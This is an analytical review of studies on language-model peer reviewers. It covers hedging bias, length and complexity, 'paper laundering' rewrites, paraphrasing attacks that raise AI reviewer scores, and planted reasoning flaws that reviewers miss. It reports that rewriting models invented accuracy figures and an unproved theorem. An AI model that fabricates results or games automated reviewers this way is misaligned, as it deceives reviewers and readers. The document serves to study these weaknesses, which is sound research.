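*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in older models that checked short answers against a reference. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of one set of correct answers when they were worded neutrally, 90% when they contained a phrase such as "I am confident", and 48% when they contained one such as "I'm not sure". The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 95%, 94% and 92% of the same answers. Human judges showed no such bias and judged the answers on correctness.

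Models can reward confidence when they compare two answers directly. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt, but by no more than 2 points under the prompt where the effect was weakest. Paper reviewers usually score one paper at a time, so this result may not apply to them.

### What the penalty means for careful authors

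Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly the author words it. An accurate author words a claim only as strongly as the evidence supports. If a reviewer takes points off for hedges whether or not the evidence calls for them, the author with the weakest evidence has the most to gain from hiding that weakness.

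The experiment provides less certain evidence that reviewers punish accurate hedging. The cautious rewrites add hedges nearly everywhere, including to things the authors must have known. In one of the researchers' own examples, the statement that decision flips "are largely balanced" becomes "appear to be largely balanced", even though the researchers had counted the flips. A careful author would state the count plainly and hedge the interpretation. A reader might fairly wonder why anyone would be unsure of a count, and might trust the paper less.

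The standard review instructions could also have encouraged the penalty, since they warned against giving the benefit of the doubt to "vague or unconvincing sections". But the warning doesn't explain Sonnet's preference, which was nearly as strong under the shorter instructions that omitted it.

Comparing accepted and rejected papers roughly tests whether the models took the strength of the evidence into account. Rejected papers presumably have weaker evidence on average, so a discerning reviewer should favor assertive wording less often for them. The models did not consistently show this pattern. Sonnet favored the assertive version for 44% of accepted papers and 37% of rejected ones, but Gemma's figures were 50% and 54%, and GPT-5.5's were 20% for both. Papers can be rejected for many reasons besides weak evidence, so this test could miss some sensitivity to the strength of the evidence.

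The rate of 13.6 hedges per thousand words is far above the norm for the field. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that abstracts at major AI conferences contained 1.88 hedges per thousand words before the release of ChatGPT and 1.45 afterwards, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed level. An author who writes "may" a few more times than usual would still hedge far less than the cautious rewrites do. If the penalty grows linearly, going from 1.5 to 4 hedges per thousand words would lower Sonnet's scores by about 0.1 points. The drop would be larger if most of the penalty comes from the first few added hedges, but the researchers did not test fluent rewrites at such moderate rates.

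Heavier hedging is normal in other disciplines. *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* (Yang and Guo, 2025) reports 7.1 hedges per thousand words in physics articles from 2020 and 8.8 in education articles. The study counted a longer list of expressions, which explains part of the difference from machine learning. Still, a penalty for hedging that rarely affects papers at an AI conference could matter a good deal at an education journal. It could also distort comparisons between kinds of work within one venue. In Thelwall's sample of eight journals, hedges were less common in the two most mathematical and technical ones, perhaps because formal results need fewer of them.

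Adding "clearly" to a normally worded paper is therefore unlikely to help most machine-learning authors much with these models, and a reader who knows the literature might hold it against them. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that the more a claim overstated its evidence, the more words of certainty it contained, such as "guaranteed" and "completely". Authors with doubts can often express them without hedge words, by giving an error range or naming the dataset on which the method failed. These experiments did not test whether a language-model reviewer would respond better to this than to a "may".

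## Do length, complex language and formatting raise scores?

Most research on length and complexity compares different papers, rather than rewritten versions of the same paper, because software can count the words and syllables in any number of papers.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 journal articles that British universities submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF). In this national assessment, experts grade research from 1 (nationally relevant) to 4 (world leading). The researchers gave ChatGPT the experts' instructions but only each article's title and abstract. They averaged repeated scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini.

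### Complex abstracts

Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

> grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word has a grade level of 16.6, roughly that of a final-year university student. Adding three words to every sentence raises the grade level by about 1.2, and so does adding one syllable to every tenth word. The formula uses only these two averages, so a word like "immunohistochemistry" raises the grade level even when readers use it daily.

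The table shows how strongly grade level correlates with scores in six fields. These are rank correlations, which would be 1 if the more complex abstract always scored higher and 0 if there were no tendency either way. The first pair of columns covers samples of 500 articles per field, and the second covers between 3,068 and 9,602 articles. (Two of the paper's tables appear to have each other's captions, so the figures follow its text.)

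| Field | ChatGPT, sample | Individual human scores, sample | ChatGPT, all articles | Departmental averages, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
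| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.177 |

ChatGPT's scores rose with complexity more than the human scores did in all six fields, though only slightly in biological sciences. ChatGPT's scores had a significant positive correlation with grade level in 23 of the REF's 34 fields and a negative correlation in one. The experts' departmental averages correlated positively with grade level in nine fields and negatively in six.

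### What a departmental average can show

The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only how many pieces of work in each department received each grade. Kousha and Thelwall therefore gave every article its department's average score. These averages can show whether departments that write more complex abstracts get better grades, but not whether complex abstracts did better than plain ones within a department, because all of a department's articles have the same score.

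Averaging by department also shrinks correlations. If complexity and quality are related the same way within and between departments, the correlation with the departmental average equals the true correlation times the square root of the share of variation in quality that lies between departments. If that share is 10%, a true correlation of 0.35 appears as 0.11. The figures in the last column could therefore be small even if experts favoured complex abstracts as much as ChatGPT did.

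The 500-article samples were meant to check for this, and the gap between ChatGPT and the human scores remained. But the individual scores in those samples are Thelwall's own estimates, not the REF panels' grades. Thelwall is an information scientist, and any errors in his estimates for clinical medicine or agriculture would shrink the correlations too.

Two other results are harder to explain this way. In modern languages, the departmental averages fell as sentences got longer (−0.198), while ChatGPT's scores showed little or no relationship. Averaging alone pulls a correlation toward zero and does not turn it negative, although strong and weak departments might specialise in different subjects. The researchers also counted citations for each article, which avoids the averaging problem, although citations measure influence rather than quality. In several biomedical and physical sciences,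 ChatGPT's scores rose with complexity while citation rates usually fell slightly. ChatGPT probably favours articles with complex abstracts more than experts do, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

### Longer abstracts and longer papers

Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT's scores rose with abstract length in 22 fields, including history (0.218) and philosophy (0.214), and fell in seven, including clinical medicine (−0.311) and biological sciences (−0.188). A simple preference for longer abstracts would have raised scores in every field. Medical journals often require abstracts with separate headings for aims, methods and results, so abstract length in medicine partly reflects the type of journal and study. The experts' departmental averages were related to abstract length in 15 fields, and in 12 of those, longer abstracts went with lower scores.

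An early study of full papers, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024), tested three reviewing systems running on GPT-4o. It sorted 1,000 papers into six groups by length and used a separate model, trained on real reviews, to turn the text of each review into a rating from 1 to 10. Longer papers got favourable ratings more often, most clearly in two of the systems.

They also gave the systems only part of each paper, with these average ratings:

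| Text supplied | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Removing everything after the introduction lowered scores by at most 0.23 points, even though this cut the methods and results. When given an empty document, LLM Review praised its "novel methodology", while the other two systems detected that there was no paper. The truncated papers scored higher than the complete ones when Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o.

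These models are now old, but the truncation test helps to interpret the length test. Cutting a paper off after its introduction removes most of its length and evidence, so if length itself had raised the ratings much, the cut should have lowered them more than it did. The trend across the six groups therefore probably came mostly from differences between the papers, though a small change in ratings near the cutoff of 6 can noticeably change how many count as favourable.

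Later comparisons of different papers gave mixed results on length. *MMReview* (2025) found that models' scores tended to rise with the number of pages or tokens (the word fragments that models read), but human scores did not follow the same pattern. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), scores for economics papers rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. But the model reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) preferred machine-written papers to human-written ones, even though the machine-written ones were shorter.

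In the most careful of these comparisons, *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had four newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini) score 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. They subtracted the average human score from each model's score, then compared this difference between the third of papers with the most of a feature and the third with the least. They adjusted for author characteristics, subject area and a prediction of the human rating from the paper's text. A positive number in the table means that the model was more generous, relative to people, toward papers with more of the feature.

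| Feature | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of main text | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Length of abstract | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Length of sentences | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Density of figures and tables | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Density of formulas | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| Length of title | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

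The negative figures for the main text don't show that the models penalize long papers, because all four models overrated weak papers by much more than average ones. Any feature that is more common in good papers therefore tends to get a negative figure. Adjusting for predicted ratings removes only part of this problem, since the prediction explains just 37% of the variation in human ratings. Still, a large reward for length would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

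The figures for titles are so much larger than the rest that they probably reflect something other than length, such as the kind of paper that gets a long title. Qin and colleagues did not change any titles to test this.

No published experiments seem to have run a proper test, which would pad or condense full papers while keeping every result. *MMReview* comes close: it removed the reference lists from the papers it gave to DeepSeek-V3. The average gap between the model's overall scores and the human ones changed by only about 0.1 points, but *MMReview* doesn't report whether the model's scores went up or down.

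Al-Amodi's test is too weak to support the conclusion that length did not cause the higher scores for abstracts with added numbers. These abstracts grew by about 40 words on average, and when they grew more, their scores did not rise more. But with only 27 abstracts, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant, and the extra words also supplied new information.

### Tables, figures and page layout

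There is even less evidence on layout. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) gave four open-weight models the same computational-linguistics papers in different file formats. The plain-text version garbled tables and equations, while the page images, which only the two Qwen models received, preserved the paper's exact appearance. The format made little difference to three models' scores, including those of both Qwen models. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, gave higher scores to papers in JSON, a format for structured data.

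The Qwen models did not score page images well above plain text, which suggests that figures and attractive pages do little to raise their scores. The evidence is indirect because Lu did not compare good and bad designs of the same paper, and models may process images less well than text.

The other evidence also suggests that appearance matters little. Qin and colleagues found that only GPT-5 mini scored papers with many figures and tables significantly more generously, and only by 0.10 points. Yang and colleagues found that reformatting tables and adding algorithm boxes helped no more than the average edit, and much less than reframing the paper.

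Layout can still affect a score by making a paper hard for a model to read. In early tests by Biswas and colleagues, the model misread equations and tables. Similar errors might partly explain why papers with many formulas scored lower in the study by Qin and colleagues, who also extracted their text from PDFs. A paper that loses points this way does so because of a reading error rather than the model's response to its appearance.

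### Why rewriting for complexity may not help

Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles with complex abstracts. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited papers' vocabulary and sentence structure to sound more native or less native, the scores hardly changed. Both findings can be true, because complex abstracts could score higher for reasons other than their complexity.

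The most likely reason is that complex abstracts tend to describe kinds of research that the model scores higher. Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier work in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to tourism research that used complex statistics and lower scores to surveys. In library and information science, models seemed to score theory, experiments and algorithms higher than studies of libraries and students. Statistical and laboratory methods have long names, and an author can't shorten them without changing what the abstract reports.

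Differences between types of article could be enough to produce this correlation. Suppose half the articles in a field are laboratory studies and half are surveys, and complexity and score are unrelated within each group. If the laboratory abstracts average one within-group standard deviation higher on both complexity and the model's score, the correlation across the field is 0.2. Kousha and Thelwall found similar correlations in engineering (0.215) and chemistry (0.212). If experts don't also favor laboratory studies, their scores will show a weaker correlation, as in the REF data. The model would still be biased, but toward certain methods, and using longer words would not raise a survey article's score.

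Another possible reason is that ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts. A model may rely more on style when it has only a couple of hundred words than when it can read the experiments. Qin and colleagues used full papers and found small figures for sentence length, which fits this explanation. But their papers all came from machine learning, where style may vary less than it does across medicine. Ye and colleagues' results with truncated papers also suggest that having the full text made little difference to older models' scores.

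The models could differ as well. None of the three that Kousha and Thelwall used was among the six in the rewriting experiment. In the study by Qin and colleagues, GPT-5 mini had the strongest association with sentence length of the four models, while Claude's was not significant. So some models may respond to complex prose more than others, though the six in the rewriting experiment behaved alike.

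The rewriting experiment was also not designed to test complexity. Its rewrites left most sentences unchanged, so they may have changed the grade level very little, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of complexity.

One experiment did find that changing the wording raised scores. In *LLM-REVal*, a language model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once it had polished 40% of the text. Because the experiment compared originals with rewrites, the gain could come from a more confident tone, or from the reviewer model's bias toward machine-written prose, as easily as from complexity. To isolate complexity, researchers would have to write two versions of each REF abstract, one with longer words and sentences and one with shorter ones, keep the technical terms and findings the same, and score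 both versions with the models Kousha and Thelwall used.

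## How much can an automatic rewrite raise a paper's score?

Most of the experiments so far changed one feature of the writing at a time, but an author who wants a higher score can ask a language model to change all of them at once. Baumann and colleagues tried this with 60 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, and scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. They call it paper laundering when an automatic rewrite raises these scores without improving the science.

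### The experiment

A model first reviewed each paper. A rewriting model then received the paper's source text and that review, including the score, and rewrote the whole paper in one pass. Its instructions were to resolve every criticism, answer the reviewer's questions, keep all the figures and tables, and stay within 5% of the original length. No person checked the new version before a model reviewed it. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

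The researchers tested 24 combinations of two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), three reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and four sets of instructions. Three of the sets are close paraphrases of each other, and the fourth adds a request for phrasing that would sway an automated reviewer. Scores rose significantly in nearly every combination (p < 0.001). All the combinations use the same 60 papers, so they aren't independent tests, but a gain this consistent is unlikely to be noise. Regression to the mean can't explain it either, because the researchers chose the papers at random, not for low scores, so lucky and unlucky first scores should roughly cancel.

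All three reviewers raised scores much more often than they lowered them. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with every reviewer and every set of instructions. The two GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude did, perhaps because models favor text from their own family and both rewriters were GPT models.

The gain seems to depend a good deal on the rewriter. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review an earlier draft of their own article and printed the review. According to that review, the draft reported a gain of 0.28 points with GPT-5.1 as the only rewriter, and 42% to 48% of papers improved. Yang and colleagues repeated the single rewrite with Claude models as both rewriter and reviewer. The gain was 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly three papers in ten gained a full point or more. The effect doesn't require a GPT model, though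 it was smaller without one.

It is hard to say how many decisions a gain of 0.45 would change. Scores averaged 7.3 from GPT, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from the human reviewers, and the scale puts the acceptance threshold between 4 and 6. Many papers had therefore already passed the threshold with the AI reviewers before rewriting. The gain would matter more at a conference that ranks papers and accepts a fixed share, because it would lift a paper past competitors of similar quality. That advantage would shrink as more authors used the same method.

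### What changed in the text

Baumann and colleagues counted the words that the rewrites added and removed. The table gives averages per paper.

| Kind of word | Added | Removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging ("may", "suggests", "approximately") | 52.4 | 29.4 | +23.0 |
| Emphasis ("strong", "robust", "crucial") | 33.5 | 23.0 | +10.5 |
| Transitions ("however", "therefore") | 43.9 | 47.1 | −3.2 |
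| Common academic words ("propose", "framework", "novel") | 218.9 | 223.7 | −4.8 |

The reported 78% rise in hedging compares the words added with the words removed, so it doesn't mean that the rewritten papers contained 78% more hedges. The categories are also crude, because "robust" is often a technical term in machine learning and "approximately" before a number usually indicates rounding rather than doubt.

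The researchers also closely read five rewrites chosen at random from those that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic. Abstracts sounded more confident, introductions claimed more contributions, and conclusions made the results seem more relevant. But some rewrites invented content. One added a section of made-up accuracy figures for an experiment that the paper's authors had never reported. Another added a theorem with no proof in the original, and others added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

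These inventions make the 0.45-point gain harder to interpret. A reviewer that raises a score because a paper seems to report another experiment is responding to apparent evidence, and it can't easily tell from the PDF that the numbers are false. That is a serious weakness in automated review, but it differs from being swayed by style. The five papers all had large gains, so inventions may be less common in the rest, and nobody has measured how much of the average gain depends on them. Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to stylistic changes, but their evidence doesn't establish this.

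Bolder wording alone probably explains little of the gain. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, assertive rewrites scored at most 0.12 points higher than the originals. That experiment used different models as reviewers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain came from the replies to criticism and the added material.

### Why did papers with more hedges score higher?

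The increase in hedging is surprising, because the cautious rewrites in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues lost points for heavy hedging. At least three explanations could reconcile this loss with the gains Baumann and colleagues found.

Suppose an ICLR submission has about 7,500 words. At that length, 23 extra hedging words come to about three per thousand, while the cautious rewrites added about 12 per thousand. If the penalty is proportional to the increase, the smaller increase would lower a paper's score by about 0.1 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and even less with GPT-5.5. The other changes could easily outweigh that.

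The hedges may also have been better placed. The rewriting model was given the review and told to scope claims appropriately. If the reviewer had called a claim too broad, adding "typically" to it would address the complaint. The cautious rewrites, by contrast, hedged almost everywhere. A reviewer might well reward hedges that address a complaint but penalize hedging throughout the paper.

The review instructions differed too. Baumann and colleagues told their reviewers to reward authors for being upfront about limitations, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues warned theirs against giving vague sections the benefit of the doubt. A hedge such as "may" could therefore be read as honesty under the first instructions and as vagueness under the second. But the instructions can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 penalized hedging almost as much without the warning.

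The difference in amount is the simplest explanation for why the added hedges did little harm, but it doesn't show whether they helped. An easy test would be to delete them from the rewritten papers and review the papers again. Higher scores would mean that the hedges had lowered scores by less than the other changes raised them, whereas lower scores would mean that well-placed hedges were part of the reason for the gain.

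### Rewritten papers resemble one another

Baumann and colleagues also measured whether rewriting made the papers more similar to each other. They computed an embedding of each paper's abstract and introduction before and after rewriting, and compared the papers in pairs. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, about 6.5%. This is a large shift, about one standard deviation of the normal variation between pairs.

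The article gives the number of pairs as 6,903, although 60 papers form only 1,770. Its significance test also treats pairs that share a paper as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt the direction of the change. The AI reviews of different papers also became slightly more alike, with similarity rising from 0.646 to 0.657 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.553 to 0.564 for Claude.

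The researchers worry that scientific writing will converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. Their experiment shows convergence, but not that the reviewers' preferences caused it. Closely related models rewrote every paper under nearly identical instructions, which would probably make papers more alike whatever the reviewers preferred. Authors who used different models and edited the results would presumably converge less. If the papers that moved closest to the others also gained the most points, that would connect the shared style to the reward.

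### Repeated rewriting

The rewriting model in this experiment had only one attempt. Three other studies adjusted the wording repeatedly in response to a reviewer's feedback and reported larger gains.

In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) changed only the wording of abstracts, not their meaning. Average scores under ICLR's instructions rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, compared with 4.6 after ordinary paraphrasing. Gal and colleagues also changed only the abstract, and where the rewording succeeded, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Yang and colleagues kept the methods, experiments and numerical results fixed, and scores rose by an average of 1.21 points across three reviewers.

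These figures are not directly comparable with each other or with the 0.45. The averages from Gal and colleagues leave out papers where the rewording failed, and it clearly succeeded for only about 38% of the rejected conference papers they tested. Kaneko used only papers with low initial scores, so regression to the mean may account for some of the increase. Keeping the best-scoring of many versions also tends to select lucky scores, so the gain may be overstated unless new reviews confirm it.

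Yang and colleagues also found that the gains leveled off at scores of about 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's weaknesses were concrete gaps in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. Rewording could make such a paper look borderline, but the missing experiments still held it back, so the reviewers were not judging by presentation alone. This limit applies to the models and methods tested in the study, and a more persistent author might get past it.

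### Did the papers deserve their higher scores?

Rewriting might make papers better, and an overall score may properly include some credit for clarity. Baumann and colleagues asked for a single overall rating, so we can't tell from their results whether the reviewers were giving that credit or rating the science more highly.

They accept that AI can make papers more readable and correct their grammar, but argue that laundering goes further because no person oversees it, it adds no experiments, and it targets the AI reviewer's preferences. They add that authors are responsible for everything in their papers and could unknowingly commit plagiarism or misconduct. They also argue that papers would become more uniform even if each one became clearer.

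These are good reasons to object to laundering, but most of them don't show whether the scores were too high. A paper could become clearer, deserve a better score and still help make papers dull and uniform. The invented results are stronger evidence, since a paper with made-up numbers is worse than the original however well it reads. If they were common, they would show that the scores were too high, but the researchers looked for them in only five papers.

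The studies that held more of the paper fixed provide better evidence. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. After the rewrite, the reviewer softened this criticism and also listed the same two datasets among the paper's strengths. Better prose might help a reader understand why the authors chose those datasets, but it doesn't add any. Gal and colleagues found that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and that the new abstracts were no more fluent by an automatic measure. If the reviewers had mainly been rewarding clarity, presentation should have gained the most. Kaneko found that a further paraphrase removed part of the gain, which suggests that some of the gain depended on particular phrases.

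### What would a blind human rating add?

All of this evidence is indirect. A more direct test would ask experts to score both versions of each paper without telling them which was the original. If the experts' scores rose as much as the models' did, the models would be responding to something that people value too. If theirs rose by 0.2 points and the models' by 0.45, the remaining 0.25 would still need explaining. The experts should rate soundness and clarity separately, and they would need enough time to notice invented results, since a hurried human reviewer could also mistake them for real evidence.

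The closest thing to such a test so far used a different rewriting system. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, built a system that revises a paper's text to raise its predicted impact and is instructed not to change the scientific content. They showed people with machine-learning expertise the original and revised versions of 364 papers, without saying which was which, and asked which was of higher quality. Three people judged each pair, and a majority preferred the revision in 287 cases (79%). All three preferred the revision in 174 cases and the original in 12.

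This result supports the objection by showing that knowledgeable readers often prefer automatic rewrites. It doesn't show that the higher scores in the other experiments were fair. A reader can prefer the clearer of two versions and still consider them equally sound, and that preference doesn't measure how many points apart they are. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their system may have introduced subtle inaccuracies despite its instructions.

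Kaneko ran a narrower human check, asking three doctoral students whether reworded abstracts kept their meaning and sounded natural. The students rated them about as highly as ordinary paraphrases. Gal and colleagues assumed that experts would rate both versions of a paper about equally, but did not collect expert ratings.

Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of papers blind, to see whether the scientific content matched. By the researchers' standard, it did in 20 pairs. On average, the raters gave the experimental setup 1.93 out of 2 for staying the same, but the conclusions and main claims only 0.97. So the experiments had hardly changed, but the claims about them often had. A higher soundness score was reasonable if the new claims fit the evidence better, but the score should have fallen if they went further beyond it. The raters judged only whether the claims differed,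 so their ratings don't show which happened.

None of these studies had experts score both versions on the scale that the models used. Such a study would be affordable, though not small. Suppose one expert's score typically differs by 1.5 points from the average that many experts would give the same paper. With 60 papers and three new reviewers for each version, the study would need 360 reviews, and its estimate of the average gain in human scores would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points. That is enough to distinguish a gain of 0.45 from no gain, but not from a gain of 0.2. Halving the margin would take four times as many papers. Some reviewers would probably recognize a language model's prose, so the comparison would not be fully blind.

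## Do reviews become harsher when a paper's reasoning is broken?

The reverse of a rewriting experiment keeps the prose fluent and breaks the reasoning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that heavy hedging lowered a paper's score by up to 0.8 points, depending on the model. If a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results lowers the score by less than that, it is fair to say that the reviewer rewards style over substance. Sensitivity to wording is a much smaller problem if the drop is three points.

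### Breaking the link between results and claims

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran the fullest experiment of this kind. They treat an empirical paper's argument, which they call its research logic, as a chain. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. A paper is sound only if every link holds. A reviewer can check the links from results to findings without searching the literature, because the paper itself states the results, conclusions and findings.

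The researchers began with about 13,000 openly licensed papers from ACL and EMNLP (two computational-linguistics conferences), NeurIPS and ICLR. All had been accepted, which made them more likely to be sound before editing. After discarding papers that software could not convert cleanly to text, the researchers drew a test sample of 138 and kept the 133 with empirical findings. GPT-4o-mini then mapped each paper's research logic and broke it in up to three ways, each in a separate copy.

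| What the edit breaks | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition | A model that beat certain earlier systems now "outperforms all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments never produced | A 5% gain in accuracy gains a companion of 7% |
| Result | Weakens or negates a result that a conclusion depends on | A consistency score in a table drops from 0.907 to 0.807 |

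The 7% example comes from a paper on training language models to reason about mathematics. The original reports a 5% increase in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4o-mini invented the larger gain, added it to the conclusion, and rewrote the matching sentence in the paper. A language model then had to confirm that the change was plausible and broke the logic. The new sentence reads as smoothly as the old one, but the 7% doesn't appear in the results. A careful review should point this out and probably give a lower score.

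Since any change to a paper can affect its review, the researchers also made 540 copies with harmless edits to compare with the 391 damaged ones. The harmless edits switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout.

### Twelve systems, no clear reaction

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 review systems between May and July 2025. Nine were general models prompted with either generic review instructions or the conference's own guidelines. Of the other three, TreeReviewer divides the review among several model calls, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer are models trained further on peer reviews.

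For every copy, the researchers compared the review with the same system's review of the original. They recorded the change in the number of comments about research logic, in the share of statements that were positive, and in the score. Averaging each change over all the copies gives an average treatment effect, one for the damaging edits and one for the harmless edits. The difference between them is the effect of the broken reasoning:

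> effect of broken logic = average change after damaging edits − average change after harmless edits

If scores fell by 0.5 points after damaging edits and by 0.1 after harmless ones, the effect would be −0.4. For a good reviewer, the effect should be positive for comments about research logic and negative for the other two measures.

No system showed a significant effect on any measure after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the uncorrected p-values. The last column gives the effect size, averaged over the three measures, in standard deviations of the changes that harmless edits caused. It ignores the sign, so a change in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction.

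| System | Comments on logic (p) | Positive statements (p) | Score (p) | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1, generic | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4, generic | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-14B, generic | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, guidelines | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
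| DeepSeek-14B, guidelines | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3, guidelines | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| TreeReviewer | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4, guidelines | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Two of the 36 p-values are below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce if broken logic had no effect. The ranking of the systems also means little, because with this many copies, chance alone would give an average effect size of around 0.05, and most of the systems are close to that.

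The researchers built an artificial reviewer to check that their measures could detect a good one. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, added a comment about the planted flaw, and lowered the score. The average effect size was 1.70, and all three effects were highly significant.

### How much does the null result rule out?

The artificial reviewer caught every flaw, so it doesn't show that the experiment would detect a reviewer that catches only a few. Even before the correction, an effect has to reach roughly 0.13 standard deviations to be significant. If harmless edits typically move a score by about a point, a system that noticed one flaw in ten and took off a point each time would lower the average by 0.1 points, and the experiment would more likely than not miss it. The experiment's results do make a large average penalty very unlikely.

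Three researchers in language processing checked a sample of the edits used to plant flaws. They judged that 90% of these edits damaged the paper's soundness and 91% were plausible, but only 79% kept changes to the minimum. They agreed only weakly about the damage to soundness (0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), partly because they disputed whether inserting the word "significant" amounted to a false statistical claim. Some of the planted flaws may therefore be so small that a reasonable reviewer would not change the score.

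The checkers also saw the edits highlighted. Dycke and Gurevych did not ask people to review the damaged papers normally, so we don't know how many of these flaws busy human reviewers would catch or how many points they would deduct for them.

The three kinds of damage could also push scores in opposite directions, even when reviewers notice nothing wrong. A reviewer who believes the extra 7% should think better of the paper, while one who believes a weakened result should think worse of it. The main test pools all the damaging edits, so these effects could cancel out.

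Pooling strong and weak papers can hide effects too. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on stress-testing model reviewers, split papers by the score a model had first given them. The same alterations usually lowered the scores of high-rated papers and often raised those of low-rated ones. The researchers argue that switching off the models' randomness removed regression to the mean, but it probably didn't remove all of it. A high first score may depend on accidental features of the original wording, which any edit can change. Comparing damaged copies with harmlessly edited ones largely avoids this problem, but Dycke and Gurevych's sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show how the systems treat broken reasoning in weak papers.

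### Exaggerated claims and missing methods

In *Where Do LLMs Go Wrong?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) damaged papers more crudely and also altered the reviews and the authors' replies. Their preprint, *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), gives detailed results for GPT-4o, which both made the edits and reviewed the papers. They used 508 papers that ICLR accepted in 2024. Some edits exaggerated a paper's novelty and discoveries, others removed technical details of the method, and others added typos and disorganised the text.

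The table shows the average change from the original. The sub-scores run from 1 to 4 and the overall score from 1 to 10.

| Edit | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claims | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing method details | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and disorder | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Removing details needed to judge the method did not lower the soundness score. The only significant change was a fall in the presentation score for those papers, which the researchers interpret as GPT-4o mistaking missing scientific content for bad writing. However, the average change rounds to zero, so it is weak evidence for that interpretation.

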